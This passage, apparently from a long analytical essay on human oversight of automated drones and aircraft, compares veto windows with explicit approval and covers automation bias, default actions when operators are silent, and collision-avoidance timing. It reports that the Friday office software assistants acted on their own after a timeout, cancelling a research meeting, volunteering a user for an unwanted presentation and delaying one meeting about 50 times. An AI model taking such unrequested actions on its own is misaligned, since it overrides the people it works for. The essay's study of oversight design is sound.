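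That delay is longer than any veto window in the Air Force and MIT simulators. The comparison isn't exact, because no message announced the turn to the Cali crew or counted down to it. A good announcement would have shortened the delay, though the experiment with the 757 pilots suggests some crews would have accepted the turn anyway.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known evidence about management by exception comes from the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission, bringing the total killed in the two incidents to three. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* presents the shootdowns as a case of automation bias, though it misdates them to 2004.

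Cummings and colleagues connect the shootdowns with Patriot's automatic mode, which gave crews about 15 seconds to veto a launch. They write that crews typically left the system in this mode, and that people believe the incidents resulted from problems with it. This description of usual practice does not establish which mode the system was in at each launch, how long each crew had, or whether someone ordered the missile to fire.

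Writers who use the Patriot shootdowns as an argument against management by exception need it to be true that, for both aircraft, the countdown ran out without operators vetoing the launch. If a crew member ordered a launch, that person approved a bad proposal, and a rule requiring consent would not have prevented the shootdown.

The operators' working conditions were poor under either version. Patriot batteries close to one another produced false targets on each other's screens, a known problem called ghosting. Cummings and colleagues judge that 15 seconds was too little time both to sort out false targets and to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. After the investigations, the US Army acknowledged that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. An Army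 air-defence command described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

These conditions make automation bias a less convincing explanation. If the displays were often incorrect and the crew had no time to consult anyone else, even a perfectly sceptical operator might have let the missile launch. Training operators to be more sceptical would then do little, whereas a second source of identification or more time to decide would help.

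A pilot made the same kind of mistake in a third incident. On 25 March, two days after the loss of the Tornado, the equipment in a US Air Force F-16 warned its pilot that a hostile radar was targeting him. He had to decide quickly on the basis of that warning, and he fired a missile in self-defence. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery that was aiming at him.

### Automation bias and the cost of checking

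Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which an operator fails to step in, and errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action. Olson writes that as automation took over direct control of airliners, pilots made fewer errors of commission and more of omission. An operator who fails to check a bad detour makes an error of omission under management by exception, by letting the countdown run out, and an error of commission under management by consent, by pressing "approve".

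Some of what researchers call bias may be a reasonable use of time. If the software is right 98% of the time and each check takes six seconds, the operator spends about five minutes checking for every mistake she could find. If it is right 75% of the time, she spends 24 seconds. Checking therefore catches fewer mistakes per minute as the software improves, even though each mistake does as much damage as before. Five minutes is a lot of time to spend preventing a wasted detour but very little to spend preventing an attack on a friendly aircraft.

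Operators who learn to skim proposals because most are harmless may keep skimming when one is not, as Dunlap's operators apparently did with their unmanned combat aircraft. The 2007 review that misdates the Patriot shootdowns also cites 2004 laboratory work by Cummings in which people were still likely to approve an unreliable system's recommendations.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) ran a more detailed experiment on searches for missing people, reported in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They showed viewers recordings of simulated missions in DroneResponse, the emergency-response system described earlier. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and showed drones changing their behaviour by themselves, with the reason on the screen. In some recordings, the software had misread the scene. The researchers stopped the video after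 the explanation and asked viewers what was going on.

The analysis covered answers from 78 online workers with no drone experience, who each watched one of five videos, chosen at random. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five.

In one video, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person, and the drone began tracking it. In another, it correctly identified mist, and the drone flew lower and slower. The online workers correctly answered 62.5% of the questions about the state of the mission when the software was right about the mist, but only 23% when it was wrong about the person. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person in the scene.

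Of the online workers who saw the false person, 87.5% knew what the drone was doing, and 81% either examined the video stream to verify the report or mentioned wanting to.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang may be right to interpret the results as automation bias, but the comparison allows other explanations. The two videos differ in more than whether the software was correct, because recognising a person from the air is a different task from recognising mist. Viewers of the false-person video also made ten comments about difficulty recognising objects in the stream, while viewers of the mist video made one. Someone who cannot make out a blurry shape has some reason to accept the software's label for it. As with Patriot, it is hard to separate excessive trust from a lack of good evidence.

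The viewers also had no mission at stake and could not stop the drone, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would veto a false detection. The experts' results are more worrying, even though there were only seven experts. In another video, the software falsely reported mist while a second drone correctly detected a person. All seven experts confirmed the person, but only two caught the error about the mist.

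### What silence and approval are worth as evidence

If a drone carries out a detour without a response from the operator, the record doesn't show whether she checked it and agreed, was still reading, or was looking at another drone. An approval shows that she wasn't looking at another drone when she pressed the button, but not that she had read the proposal.

A simple calculation shows how much either signal should reassure anyone. Let *r* be the share of proposals that are right, *c* the share that the operator really checks, and *d* the chance that a check exposes a bad proposal. If she never rejects a good one, the share of bad actions among those she lets through is:

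(1 − *r*)(1 − *cd*) / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *cd*)]

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time.

| Proposals she really checks | Chance that a check exposes a mistake | Bad actions among those she lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 5.0% |
| Half | 80% | 3.1% |
| All | 80% | 1.0% |
| All | 20% | 4.0% |

The same formula applies whether "lets through" means staying silent or pressing "approve". An operator who approves half the proposals out of habit gives no more assurance than one who silently ignores half of them. Checking every proposal carefully also helps little if the display makes mistakes hard to see, as the last row shows.

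Approval is still usually better evidence than silence that the operator has checked a proposal. Approval is unreliable mainly when she is habitually trusting, while silence is also unreliable when she is overloaded, has left her seat or cannot hear the alert. But even a deliberate order doesn't guarantee that someone has checked, since participants in the MIT simulation who gave every firing order by hand still made some of the eight wrongful strikes.

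MIT participants often stopped a strike by changing the drone's route, so an operator who didn't use the veto box could have already dealt with the proposed strike.

Under management by exception, an operator's silence is less ambiguous if she also has a way to agree explicitly. The DroneResponse interface had options to acknowledge what a drone was doing and to suspend it. If the operator acknowledges a detour, the log records her response, but the drone can still go ahead without one when the window closes. The designer then learns how often actions go ahead without any response.

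Response times also help show whether an operator is checking proposals. If a proper check takes about six seconds and she approves a run of detours in one second each, she is probably not checking them. A slow answer is weaker evidence that she checked, because she may have spent the time on something else.

The most direct way to measure this would be to plant known mistakes among the real proposals and count how many the operator catches, with the software blocking any she lets through. If she caught 16 out of 20, the estimate of *cd* would be 80%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Planted mistakes would take up time she needs for the several drones she may be looking after. Knowing about them might also make her more careful, so the result could overstate how well she would do without them, but in that case planting mistakes would also help her catch real ones.

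### Displays that explain the proposal

If operators miss mistakes partly because the automation gives poor feedback, showing them the reasons for each action might help. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried several ways of doing this. In an early version, a box on the screen described what the drone had detected, its response, the reason for it, and how its speed and altitude would change. They showed recordings to 26 students from a class on drone software, and 83% could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events.

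The researchers then redesigned the display. Beside each drone's icon on the map, they put a short description of the event and the drone's response, such as "mist" and "flying lower". The larger box, which now included the video frames used for the detection, appeared only when the software's confidence was low. When confidence was high, a coloured border marked the drone that was acting by itself.

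In two of the videos, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that was not there. One video gave short explanations and the other gave detailed ones. Among the online workers who saw the short explanations, 64% were aware of both reports and understood what the drones were doing about them, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed ones. Only a quarter of those who saw the detailed version noticed that the drone had switched from searching to tracking.

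The researchers recommend short explanations on this basis, but the evidence is weak. Even if all 78 workers had watched only these two videos, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 16 could easily be chance. The short explanations did not make the task feel easier either. Workload depended more on the number of events happening at once than on the length of the text. The median workload score was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, compared with 66 and 72.5 for the videos with a single event.

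Viewers can also understand a false report without noticing that it is false. A viewer could count as aware of both events while believing in the nonexistent mist. On questions about the actual state of the mission, the online workers scored 39.5% with short explanations and 32% with detailed ones, both well below the 62.5% for the single correct report of mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. This fits earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system whether or not it was right. Their own experiment can't show this, because every video included some explanation. Testing it would require a comparison group that saw the drones act without any.

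Hiding the details when confidence is high gives the operator the least help when the software is confidently wrong. In the video with the short explanations, the software reported the false mist with high confidence, so the detailed box stayed closed, and only two of the seven experts caught the mistake.

Putting the evidence next to the explanation involves a similar trade-off. It spares the operator from switching between the map and the video, which several viewers found difficult. But some viewers with the detailed box looked at its pictures of the detected person instead of the live stream. The software had based its conclusion on those frames, so they were less likely to contradict it than a new view from another angle.

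Cummings and colleagues describe a related problem with displays for matching missiles to missions. One version gave military users detailed information with a little filtering, which they generally agreed created too much work. The other was more graphical and used an algorithm to narrow the options, but users felt it left out details they needed to understand the problem completely. These results were preliminary and based on users' opinions.

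Operators responded well when the software detected a problem and alerted them. In one DroneResponse video, a mechanical failure prevented a drone from flying home as commanded. The display showed a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Manual control", and six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. Software that has mistaken an object for a person cannot send such an alert, because it has not detected an error.

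The drone study's advice also conflicts with the lesson of the cockpit experiment. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend leaving operational details, such as changes in speed and altitude, out of the explanation. But the 757 pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, and the obvious way to reveal those extra changes is to list everything the action will change.

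A designer could try to satisfy both by listing only the changes an operator would not expect. If a drone flies lower in mist, "mist" may be explanation enough. If a detour cancels an altitude limit, the cancellation should appear in the same line as the turn. To find out which changes to list, the designer could describe an event to operators, ask what they think the drone will do, and compare their answers with what the software does.

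## What the vehicle should do when nobody answers

A clear display helps only if the operator looks at it in time. In the queue example, an operator with four drones fails to answer 43% of requests within 30 seconds, and each time the vehicle takes its default action.

The earlier formula gave the difference between the rules, but a designer choosing a default also needs to know the average loss under each one when nobody answers. If *r* is the share of proposals that are right, *B* is the loss from a missed right action and *H* is the harm from a wrong one, that average loss is *rB* under consent and (1 − *r*)*H* under exception.

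Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and missing a right action costs 1.

| Harm of a wrong action | Cost of silence under consent | Cost of silence under exception | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Exception |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | Consent |

If 43% of proposals go unanswered, the average loss per proposal is 43% of these figures. Under consent, that is 0.41 whether the harm is 10 or 100. Under exception, it is 0.22 with a harm of 10 and 2.15 with a harm of 100. If operators answered faster, both losses would shrink in the same proportion, so the better default would stay the same.

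The operator's speed therefore determines how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. When a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as a missed one, slow operators strengthen the case for management by consent, although people often argue for management by exception because operators are too slow to approve everything.

### Where the comparison can mislead

The calculation assumes that operators leave the same share of proposals unanswered under both rules. The Air Force missions were too short to settle whether they do. Over a long shift, an operator who knows that the drone will go ahead without her answer may give its proposals the lowest priority.

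With a harm of 10, the expected loss from an unanswered proposal is 1.9 times as large under consent as under exception. Exception therefore remains the better default unless the operator leaves more than 1.9 times as many proposals unanswered as she would under consent. If she leaves 20% unanswered under consent, exception becomes worse once she leaves more than 38% unanswered under that rule. So the operator's speed can change which default is better if the rule itself changes how she works.

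The calculation also assumes that the designer knows *r*. Suppose a manufacturer tests 200 proposals and finds ten wrong. The best estimate of *r* is 95%, which gives a break-even harm of 19, but the true figure could easily be 92% or 98%, which would give about 12 or 49. The estimate is precise enough to choose the default if the harm is 5 or 100, but not if it is 20.

Accuracy also depends on where the vehicle flies. Suppose the software reacts to 98% of real obstacles and, by mistake, to 1% of clear stretches of route. If one stretch in ten has an obstacle, about 92% of its proposed detours are necessary. If one in a hundred has, only about half are. A default set at the factory could therefore be right where obstacles are common but wrong over open farmland.

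The proposals that nobody answers may also be worse than average. An operator can deal quickly with an obvious case and get stuck on a doubtful one, and bad weather can confuse the sensors while keeping her busy. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time on the 43% of proposals she doesn't reach. If a wrong action does 10 times the harm of missing a right one, the average loss when she doesn't answer is 0.90 under consent and 1.0 under exception. Consent is therefore slightly better, although at the overall accuracy its loss was almost twice that of exception. To set a default, a designer needs the accuracy on unanswered proposals, which someone has to check after the flight.

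### Asking, buying time and then acting

The comparison so far gives the vehicle one moment at which it either acts or gives up. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) argue in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that software can do better by planning several steps. Their work dates from 2002 and grew out of failures in their office at the University of Southern California, where each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

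The assistants learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another volunteered its user, Tambe, for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

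When nobody answers, a drone could fail by hovering until its battery is low, carrying out a bad proposal when the time to respond runs out, or postponing the decision over and over.

The five-minute limit was too rigid partly because response times varied widely. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer and about an hour on a handheld device. If an answer is equally likely to come at any moment, a five-minute limit allows time for 63% of answers from office computers but only 8% of those from handheld devices.

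The researchers replaced the limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the software follows until somebody makes the decision. A step can give the decision to a person, give it to the software, or gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Under the strategy H(5)A, the software asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides itself. Under HDHA, where D is a step that gains time, the software asks the human, gains time, gives the human longer to answer, and decides only if there is still no answer. In this notation, management by consent without a time limit is H. Management by exception resembles H(15)A with the time in seconds, except that the operator also learns in advance what the vehicle will do.

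To compare strategies, the software needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a person is to answer at each moment, how much is lost by waiting, and how much is lost by postponing the deadline. It should take a decision back when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own.

Delaying the decision helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer. The extra time is wasted if she is unlikely to answer and adds little if she is about to answer anyway. No number of delays is always best. Friday's designers penalized each further delay of a meeting more heavily and effectively banned the fourth.

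In the model, the best strategy depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, deciding alone and asking first both scored 14.6, and adding a delay cut the score to 7.7.

The new version ran from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier serious mistakes, and that the remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon. The researchers were among the users and did not run the two versions side by side, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. They also tested the idea on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, where the best strategy handed over control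 more than once in 70% of cases. Asking the best decision-maker and waiting was usually enough when delay did little harm, but when the harm grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to ask, wait briefly and then act.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for drones. It plans for one decision at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that sending a person many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. It also treats the user's answers as correct, but the 757 pilots accepted proposals that contained serious conflicts.

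Users could also overrule the calculation in advance. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, and others insisted that Friday always ask in certain situations. A drone operator could similarly forbid any automatic detour over a school, and the ban would still work if the estimate of *r* were wrong.

### Choosing the length of the window

If the operator is equally likely to answer at any moment, the model implies that the vehicle should wait as long as the chance of an answer in the next second, multiplied by the value of that answer, is greater than the loss from waiting that second. If the loss is the same every second, this comparison never changes, so the vehicle should either act at once or wait indefinitely. A limited waiting window makes sense only when the loss per second grows.

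Suppose a wrong detour loses 600 points, the software is right 95% of the time, and the operator is always right. If the software acts alone, it loses 30 points on average. Waiting *t* seconds for the operator loses *t*²/120 points, which is 30 after one minute and 120 after two. The loss accelerates because each second of hovering matters more as the battery runs down.

| Operator's average time to answer | Best window | Average cost with that window | Cost of acting at once | Average cost of waiting for her answer |
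|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 90 s | 6.6 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 40 s | 45 s | 18 | 30 | 27 |
| 120 s | 15 s | 28 | 30 | 240 |

The best window is shorter for a slower operator, because each extra second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer but does just as much harm. An operator who takes 120 seconds on average would answer within the 15-second window only 12% of the time, so the window is barely worth having, and the designer would do better to speed up her answers or give her fewer drones. If she takes 20 seconds on average, a 90-second window is almost the same as management by consent.

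The drone should wait longer when a wrong action would do more harm. If the penalty for a wrong detour were 6,000 points, every window in the table would be ten times as long. The drone whose operator averages 40 seconds would have to hover for seven and a half minutes before acting, which for most small drones amounts to requiring consent.

A real operator's chance of answering changes from moment to moment. If a proposal has gone unanswered for a minute, the radio link may have failed or the operator may have left her seat, so there is less reason to keep waiting. If she has just opened the proposal, she will probably answer within seconds. The software could therefore pause the countdown when she opens a proposal, but limit the pause in case she gets distracted.

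A longer response window may also have to start earlier, when the software has less information. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, describe this trade-off in cars that detect danger ahead. A computer that collects more information before assessing the situation raises fewer false alarms but leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning.

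In the queue example with four drones, announcing an action 60 seconds ahead instead of 30 cuts the share of unanswered proposals from 43% to 19%. If each wrong action does 10 units of harm, the expected harm from unanswered proposals under management by exception falls from 0.22 to 0.09 per proposal. But if announcing earlier also lowers the software's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the expected harm falls only to 0.19.

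A designer can also let the software calculate a window for each situation. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) describes this approach for a drone whose pilot's commands arrive late over a slow radio link while another aircraft approaches. For each combination of position, speed and heading, Tabassum and Bai estimated how long the drone could hold its course before the two aircraft came too close. The estimates ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, and most were between 5 and 10. The drone waited for its pilot if the estimate was at least 4 seconds and the software predicted no loss of safe separation in the near future. Otherwise, it took avoiding action itself.

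In 10,000 simulated encounters that used a computer model of a pilot and a delay that varied around five seconds, waiting cut the number of decisions to hand control to the drone's own avoidance system from 87,153 to 10,278. There were no near mid-air collisions. Fewer encounters broke the safe separation, but waiting had the small drawback that the drones spent about 19% more time inside it.

A fixed five-second wait did almost as well in a version of the experiment where the delay was always five seconds. This suggests that most of the gain came from waiting at all, but the experiment does not show how a fixed wait would perform when the delay varies. Similarly, Scerri and colleagues noticed that conditions for their office assistants hardly changed from one presentation slot to the next. They then found that three lines of code, which asked a person and then acted at a set point, closed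 the bidding at nearly the same times as the full planning software.

### Defaults between acting and doing nothing

When the time to answer runs out, a vehicle can ask again with a louder alarm or act on its own. Inagaki and Sheridan compare these options using the example of a driver who has not braked for a car slowing sharply ahead. In both cases the computer must recognise the danger and notice that the driver has not reacted, but a warning also requires the driver to heed it. If the computer does its part correctly 98% of the time and drivers heed 80% of warnings, automatic braking prevents 98% of the accidents and a warning prevents 78%.

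False alarms are equally frequent whether the vehicle warns or brakes, but needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, while a needless warning is only annoying. A second alarm is therefore a sensible default when a wrong action would be harmful and there is still time for a reply.

**Loitering** means circling or hovering to give the operator more time. It is worthwhile if the loss from loitering is smaller than the loss from silence under the better of the two ordinary defaults, multiplied by the increase in the chance of an answer. With a harm of 10, the better default is exception, where silence leads to a loss of 0.5. If a minute of circling raises the chance of an answer by 60 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as it adds a loss of less than 0.3. With a harm of 19 or more, the loss under the better default is 0.95, and the limit for the same minute rises to 0.57. Loitering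 is least useful when a wrong action does little harm, because the drone could go ahead without an answer. Like Friday's delays, loitering needs a limit, or a drone could circle until it has to fly home.

**A partial action** keeps the vehicle moving without committing it to the whole proposal. In the crane example, drone A could fly the first 100 metres of its detour over an empty field and stop before the houses, where its map might be incomplete. This gives the operator a few more seconds with little downside, provided the first part suits any answer she might give. If she would have sent the drone to the left of the crane, starting to the right wastes time. Once the drone is moving, she may also assume that someone has already decided.

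The vehicle can ask a second operator, which works if that person has time and knows enough to judge the request. If two operators each fail to answer 43% of requests in time, and their delays are unrelated, both will fail on only about 18%. But a storm that overloads one operator will probably overload the other, and each may leave the request to her colleague. The second operator also has to find out what the drone was doing before she can judge its proposal.

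When nobody answers, a system can sometimes use flight records to decide what to do. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) describes a system for guarding places such as airports against unauthorised drones. If a drone is not broadcasting its identity, the system searches the records of authorised flights for someone who might be flying it. If it finds nobody, it can stop the drone at once, for example by jamming its signals. If it finds a likely operator, it contacts that person and, depending on the outcome, tolerates the drone, stops it immediately or stops it after a timeout. The researchers tested the design only in simulation, so the study does not show how quickly real operators would reply.

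The vehicle also needs a way to handle an answer that arrives after it has acted. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted. The computer in those experiments never misjudged the situation, so drivers disliked being blocked even when the system was right. A drone operator might accept a detour that began while she was busy, but object if the drone then ignored her late order to go the other way.

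In Tabassum and Bai's compromise for late commands, the drone carried out the pilot's command if it was still safe. If not, the software looked for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot had chosen, then for one in the same plane (a left turn instead of a right, or a climb instead of a descent), and finally for any safe manoeuvre. On average, 84% of the late commands that were no longer safe still led to a manoeuvre in the pilot's chosen direction, and the rest led to one in the same plane.

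An unanswered request is a different problem when the vehicle needs the operator to take over the controls. The driver of an automated car may miss such a request, or notice it and not know what to do. Inagaki (2018) concludes that the best type of request keeps the automation in control until the system confirms that the driver has taken over. A drone could do the same, as long as it can still fly safely by itself. If it can't, it needs a fallback that requires no answer, such as landing on a site that the operator approved before take-off.

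## Collision avoidance

A drone on a collision course may have less than a minute to act, too little time to find a second operator or land on an approved site. Because a missed turn can destroy two aircraft and an unnecessary one wastes some fuel, the earlier comparison of consequences favours management by exception. Collision avoidance is therefore the clearest case for acting without approval, but the evidence supports this only for roughly the last half-minute. Before that, the pilot usually has time to decide.

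### From the first caution to the last-moment turn

Pilots on board avoid other traffic partly by looking out of the window. Large drones instead carry a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radar and radio and warns the pilot on the ground. Its first job is to keep the drone "well clear" of other aircraft. During cruise, a drone is no longer well clear when it is within 140 metres vertically of another aircraft and the two are on course to pass within about 1,200 metres horizontally in roughly 35 seconds or less. Its second job is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within about 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

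The table shows the approximate sequence for two aircraft heading straight for each other. It combines timings from two NASA studies, *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) and *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues).

| Time before closest approach | Alert | Expected response |
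|---|---|---|
| 90 s | Yellow caution, with the headings and heights to avoid | The pilot picks a manoeuvre and normally clears it with air traffic control |
| 60 s | Red warning, in some systems | The pilot manoeuvres at once and tells the controller afterwards |
| 30 s | Resolution advisory, a command such as "Turn left" or "Climb" | The pilot or the autopilot obeys at once, and the pilot tells the controller afterwards |

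ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for larger drones, does both jobs. It goes from the caution to the resolution advisory without a separate red warning. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, explain how it selects an advisory. The designers calculated in advance how good each action would be in each situation, allowing for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what it will do. The software looks up the results in flight from about five gigabytes of tables. The system handles turns and climbs separately because the combined problem was too large to solve.

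### How long remote pilots take

In the multi-drone study, 15 military drone pilots flew three 40-minute simulated missions with one, three and five drones. Each mission contained six conflicts. The pilots had to choose every avoiding manoeuvre themselves, and the researchers timed them from the alert until they sent the command.

| Drones | Response to a caution | Response to a warning | Time off course after avoiding traffic | Extra time spent circling a target |
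|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 s | 8.6 s | 46 s | 16 s |
| 3 | 19.9 s | 10.1 s | 60 s | 76 s |
| 5 | 19.2 s | 11.2 s | 70 s | 214 s |

The number of drones did not significantly affect how fast the pilots answered either kind of alert. Extra drones did hurt mission performance, as pilots left drones circling for minutes after the drones had finished a task. Pilots kept the drones well clear in 99% of the conflicts. Of the three failures, one came from a late response and two from returning to the original course too soon.

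Pilots had more difficulty when two drones received cautions at once. They took about 17 seconds to move the drone they were already looking at and 30 seconds to move the other one. A caution turns into a warning after about 30 seconds, and pilots sometimes noticed the second conflict only then. This is the queue of requests described earlier, with only two items. Pilots in the experiment met a conflict about every seven minutes, and a pilot who rarely sees one might well be slower.

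### The five-second assumption

According to Stroeve and colleagues, the logic of ACAS Xu is based on a response within 5 seconds of a first resolution advisory, and within 2.5 seconds of any later one in the same dimension (turning, or climbing and descending). Smith and colleagues say the 5 seconds comes from TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system for crewed aircraft, whose pilots have the controls in front of them. A slow or reluctant crew could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection TCAS II provides, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

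*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports a preliminary test in which remote pilots missed the response-time target. They averaged 7.4 seconds to enter a commanded turn, 4.5 seconds for a climb or descent, and 9.1 seconds when the advisory required both. The researchers then changed the control station to fill in the commanded manoeuvre automatically, so the pilot had only to click "Send".

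This is management by consent with a very short deadline, which pilots usually met. Sixteen military drone pilots, each flying one simulated drone, responded to first advisories in 2.9 seconds on average and met the 5-second target 97% of the time. For later advisories, they averaged 2.7 seconds and met the 2.5-second target 70% of the time. Pilots in the multi-drone study had asked for the same feature.

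The result weakens the claim that avoidance is too fast for management by consent, but the timing stopped when the pilot sent the command, so it left out the radio link delay. Stroeve and colleagues report that the detect-and-avoid standard allows up to one second for data to reach the ground, half a second to display the traffic, and one second for the command to travel back. With the full 2.5 seconds of delay, a drone would start to respond an average of 5.4 seconds after the advisory. For later advisories, the link delay alone could use up all the time allowed for a response. Tabassum and Bai cite round trips of 0.2 to 10 seconds, so some links are slower still. A pilot with several drones would also need two or three seconds to switch to the one in danger.

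A pilot who clicks "Send" in 2.9 seconds, less than half the time the crane example allowed for a check, is mostly trusting the software. Consent this fast does more to keep the pilot informed than to catch mistakes. Pilots did use some judgement on later advisories. ACAS Xu revised its target heading four or five times in a typical encounter, and pilots followed only 51% of the revisions, often because they were already turning in the right direction.

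### What a late turn costs

A simple calculation shows how much the seconds matter. Suppose a drone flies at 160 knots and turns at 3 degrees per second, as in the ACAS Xu simulation, while another aircraft approaches head-on without turning. After turning for *t* seconds, the drone has moved sideways by:

1,570 m × (1 − cos 3*t*°)

| Delay before the turn starts | Sideways distance if the advisory comes 30 s ahead | Sideways distance if it comes 15 s ahead |
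|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,490 m | 400 m |
| 5 s | 1,170 m | 210 m |
| 10 s | 790 m | 50 m |

With 30 seconds' notice, even a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond misses the other aircraft by a wide margin, but with 15 seconds' notice the same delay leads to a near mid-air collision if the two aircraft are at the same height. The calculation ignores the time the drone takes to bank, and an intruder that turned towards the drone would reduce every miss distance.

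A pilot may realistically have little warning of a collision risk. In the ACAS Xu simulation, the drone's radar had a range of only about 12 kilometres for detecting aircraft that were not broadcasting their position. The scripted aircraft of this kind approached head-on, and the caution became a resolution advisory after about 16 seconds on average. In 37 of 65 such encounters, the advisory arrived before the pilot had manoeuvred. The case for letting a drone act by itself is therefore strongest when an intruder appears late or the pilot is slow or out of contact. Average response times hide slow responses, and Stroeve and colleagues note that some in NASA's ACAS Xu simulations took more than ten seconds.

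### What ACAS Xu may do by itself

An autopilot may carry out a resolution advisory automatically. The drone turns without first giving the remote pilot a veto window, and the pilot may override the turn afterwards. A five-second countdown would take as long as the pilot response it was meant to replace.

Delay weakens the remote pilot's power to override an automatic turn. If she needs 2.9 seconds to react and the link adds 2.5, the drone will have turned about 15 degrees before her command reaches it. Reversing the turn at that point could be worse than finishing it, particularly if the other aircraft is also avoiding the drone. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots asked for a more prominent display, a sound when the automation takes control, and a way to disengage it in one simple step.

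Smith and colleagues tested automatic responses directly, using a related system for helicopters and similar aircraft. Twelve helicopter pilots each flew twenty encounters in a simulator. In ten, the aircraft responded to advisories automatically within a second. In the other ten, the pilots followed the advisories by hand, taking two seconds on average to respond. There were no near mid-air collisions in either condition, but the aircraft lost well clear in 65 of the 120 manual encounters and 68 of the 120 automatic ones. Pilots were told to ignore the earlier cautions in both conditions, which explains the high figures.

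Automation therefore saved almost no time in that experiment, but the pilots were sitting in the aircraft with a control stick, no radio delay and no other tasks. The researchers think the pilots' manual times are probably the fastest anyone could reasonably expect. A remote pilot with five drones has much more to gain from automation.

The pilots overrode the automatic manoeuvre in eight of the 120 encounters, usually because it was taking them too close to the ground. The system had no terrain data. A drone that avoids traffic automatically at low altitude needs a terrain map in its avoidance software, because its pilot may be too late to correct a dangerous manoeuvre.

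Returning to the original route caused more trouble than avoiding the intruder. Pilots overrode the automatic return in 14 encounters, often because the autopilot was going to complete a full circle that could take the aircraft back towards the intruder. The four most serious losses of separation in the experiment all happened when pilots returned to course too early. Under the detect-and-avoid standard, a drone's pilot needs the controller's approval to return to course after an advisory, but not for the avoiding manoeuvre. Waiting for approval at that stage does little harm, because the danger has passed.

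### The fighter that pulls up by itself

The best record of a machine taking control without first getting the pilot's consent comes from fighter aircraft. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

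An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots, who found that the alarms came too early, ignored them or switched them off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the aims of Auto GCAS's developers in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From the results, the developers found the point after which pilots would no longer regard a recovery as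 a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

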